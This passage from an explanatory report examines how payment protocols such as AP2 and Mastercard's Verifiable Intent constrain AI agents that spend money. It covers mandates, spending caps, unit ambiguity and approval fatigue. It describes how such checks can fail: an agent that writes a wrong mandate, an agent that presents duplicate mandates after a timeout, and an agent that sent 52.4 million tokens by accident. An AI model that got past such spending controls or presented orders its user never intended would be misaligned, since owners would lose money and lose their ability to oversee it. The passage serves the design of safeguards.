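1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent writes open mandates with the conditions it has understood.
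2. A trusted screen displays them. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
3. The agent later puts together an order, and the seller signs its details.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the user's conditions and issues a token for it.
6. The seller checks the order in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

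If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve the closed mandates directly.

AP2 does not allow the software behind the trusted screen to use a language model, and it requires ordinary deterministic code for all the checks. A hash of the seller's order links the order to the mandates, so changing the order after approval breaks the link.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set on a payment, including a range for the amount, a total budget, approved recipients, a range of dates, and how often the agent may pay. Yin's permissions lack these rules on content. A limit of one payment per day, for example, would have blocked the second bitcoin purchase, three minutes after the first.

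A checkout mandate can also specify items and quantities. If the buyer who wanted one box of tea had signed a mandate for one box, the seller's software would have rejected an order for a hundred.

Mastercard has published a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, with a specification and sample code that anyone can use. It builds on standards from the FIDO Alliance and other bodies, and Mastercard designed it to work with other payment networks too. Linas, who writes a financial technology newsletter, lists its conditions as amount caps, approved sellers, budget periods and product categories. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that it is compatible with AP2 and has Google's support.

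### Errors that a valid mandate permits

Verifiable Intent, which Linas describes as proof that an agent is doing "exactly what its human authorized", can only prove that the agent followed the terms in the mandate. If a user signs a mandate for groceries up to $200, an agent that spends $190 on the wrong groceries has still complied.

The mandate may be wrong, because the agent writes it. One of AP2's examples is a mandate for women's sneakers in size 9. If the user had asked for size 10 and approved the mandate without noticing, every later check would confirm that the order was for size 9. AP2 requires the agent to repeat the order back to the user, but the user still has to read it. A seller that is unsure can also require the user to return and confirm.

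Spending limits can also fail when their units are unclear. The table in AP2's documentation requires the maximum amount to be a whole number of cents, but the example below it uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read this as cents would refuse a $50 purchase because the limit would be about one dollar. Software that read the sneaker example's maximum of 20000 as dollars would allow purchases up to $20,000 instead of the intended $200. The budget condition doesn't specify a unit. A typed money value would remove the ambiguity if everyone who checks the mandate used it.

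Budgets and frequency limits also work only if the company checking a mandate stores earlier payments, because a single mandate doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. Farigate, a small company that sells software for checking AP2 mandates, records both limits but doesn't yet enforce them. Ten payments of $200 could each pass its other checks even if the user had signed a budget of $1,000.

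AP2 tries to prevent duplicate orders by forbidding the agent to present another open mandate until it receives notice that the previous attempt failed. The protection therefore depends partly on the agent following this rule. After a timeout, the agent might present another mandate anyway, or keep waiting for a notice that never comes.

A mandate also can't show whether the purchase is still needed. If the café owner bought beans in person yesterday, an agent with a valid mandate can buy them again today.

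### Whether people read what they approve

A common objection to previews is that people stop reading them after a while, a problem known as approval fatigue. Yin expects a person to compare a preview with their request in a fraction of a second, but tested only models. A fingerprint proves that the user was there to approve a payment, but they may not have read the amount. None of the experiments on payment agents covered so far measured how often people approve a wrong preview, so the size of the problem is unknown.

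Having a person approve every payment would probably be impractical for some agents. The average x402 buyer on Base made about 689 payments in a month, worth about $38 in total. At ten seconds each, reading the previews would take almost two hours a month. At the 0.75% error rate considered earlier, someone who approved every payment without reading the preview would be right more than 99% of the time, so they would have little reason to start reading.

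Spending limits can reduce the number of previews. The owner could let the agent make payments under $5 without asking, up to $50 a month, and require approval for anything else. Errors in payments the owner didn't review could then cost at most $50 a month, and the owner would have few enough previews to read each one carefully.

The preview should also flag anything unusual about the payment. People are less likely to approve "Send your entire LOBSTAR balance, over 800 times your last purchase" out of habit than "Send 52,439,000 LOBSTAR", which looks routine, especially to someone used to tokens worth a fraction of a cent.

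### Whether limits defeat the purpose of an agent

People give an agent money so that it can act without them, but each refused payment requires them to intervene. In Yin's record of scheduled purchases, the agent asked a person for help in 28 of 87 runs. An owner who gets too many such requests may raise the limits until they no longer protect anything, or stop using the agent.

pashpashpash describes the appeal of removing restrictions. For weeks, Pash kept his agent away from money and from everyone but himself. It was harmless, but he got bored, so he gave it $50,000 and told it to have fun. He doesn't argue against limits, however. His retrospective acknowledges the tension between moving fast and protecting people.

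The agent's usual gifts were worth a few hundred dollars each. On the day of the accident, it also hired people around the world for small tasks and paid them $500 each. A cap of $500 per payment would have allowed all of these payments without Pash's approval and blocked the transfer of 52.4 million tokens.
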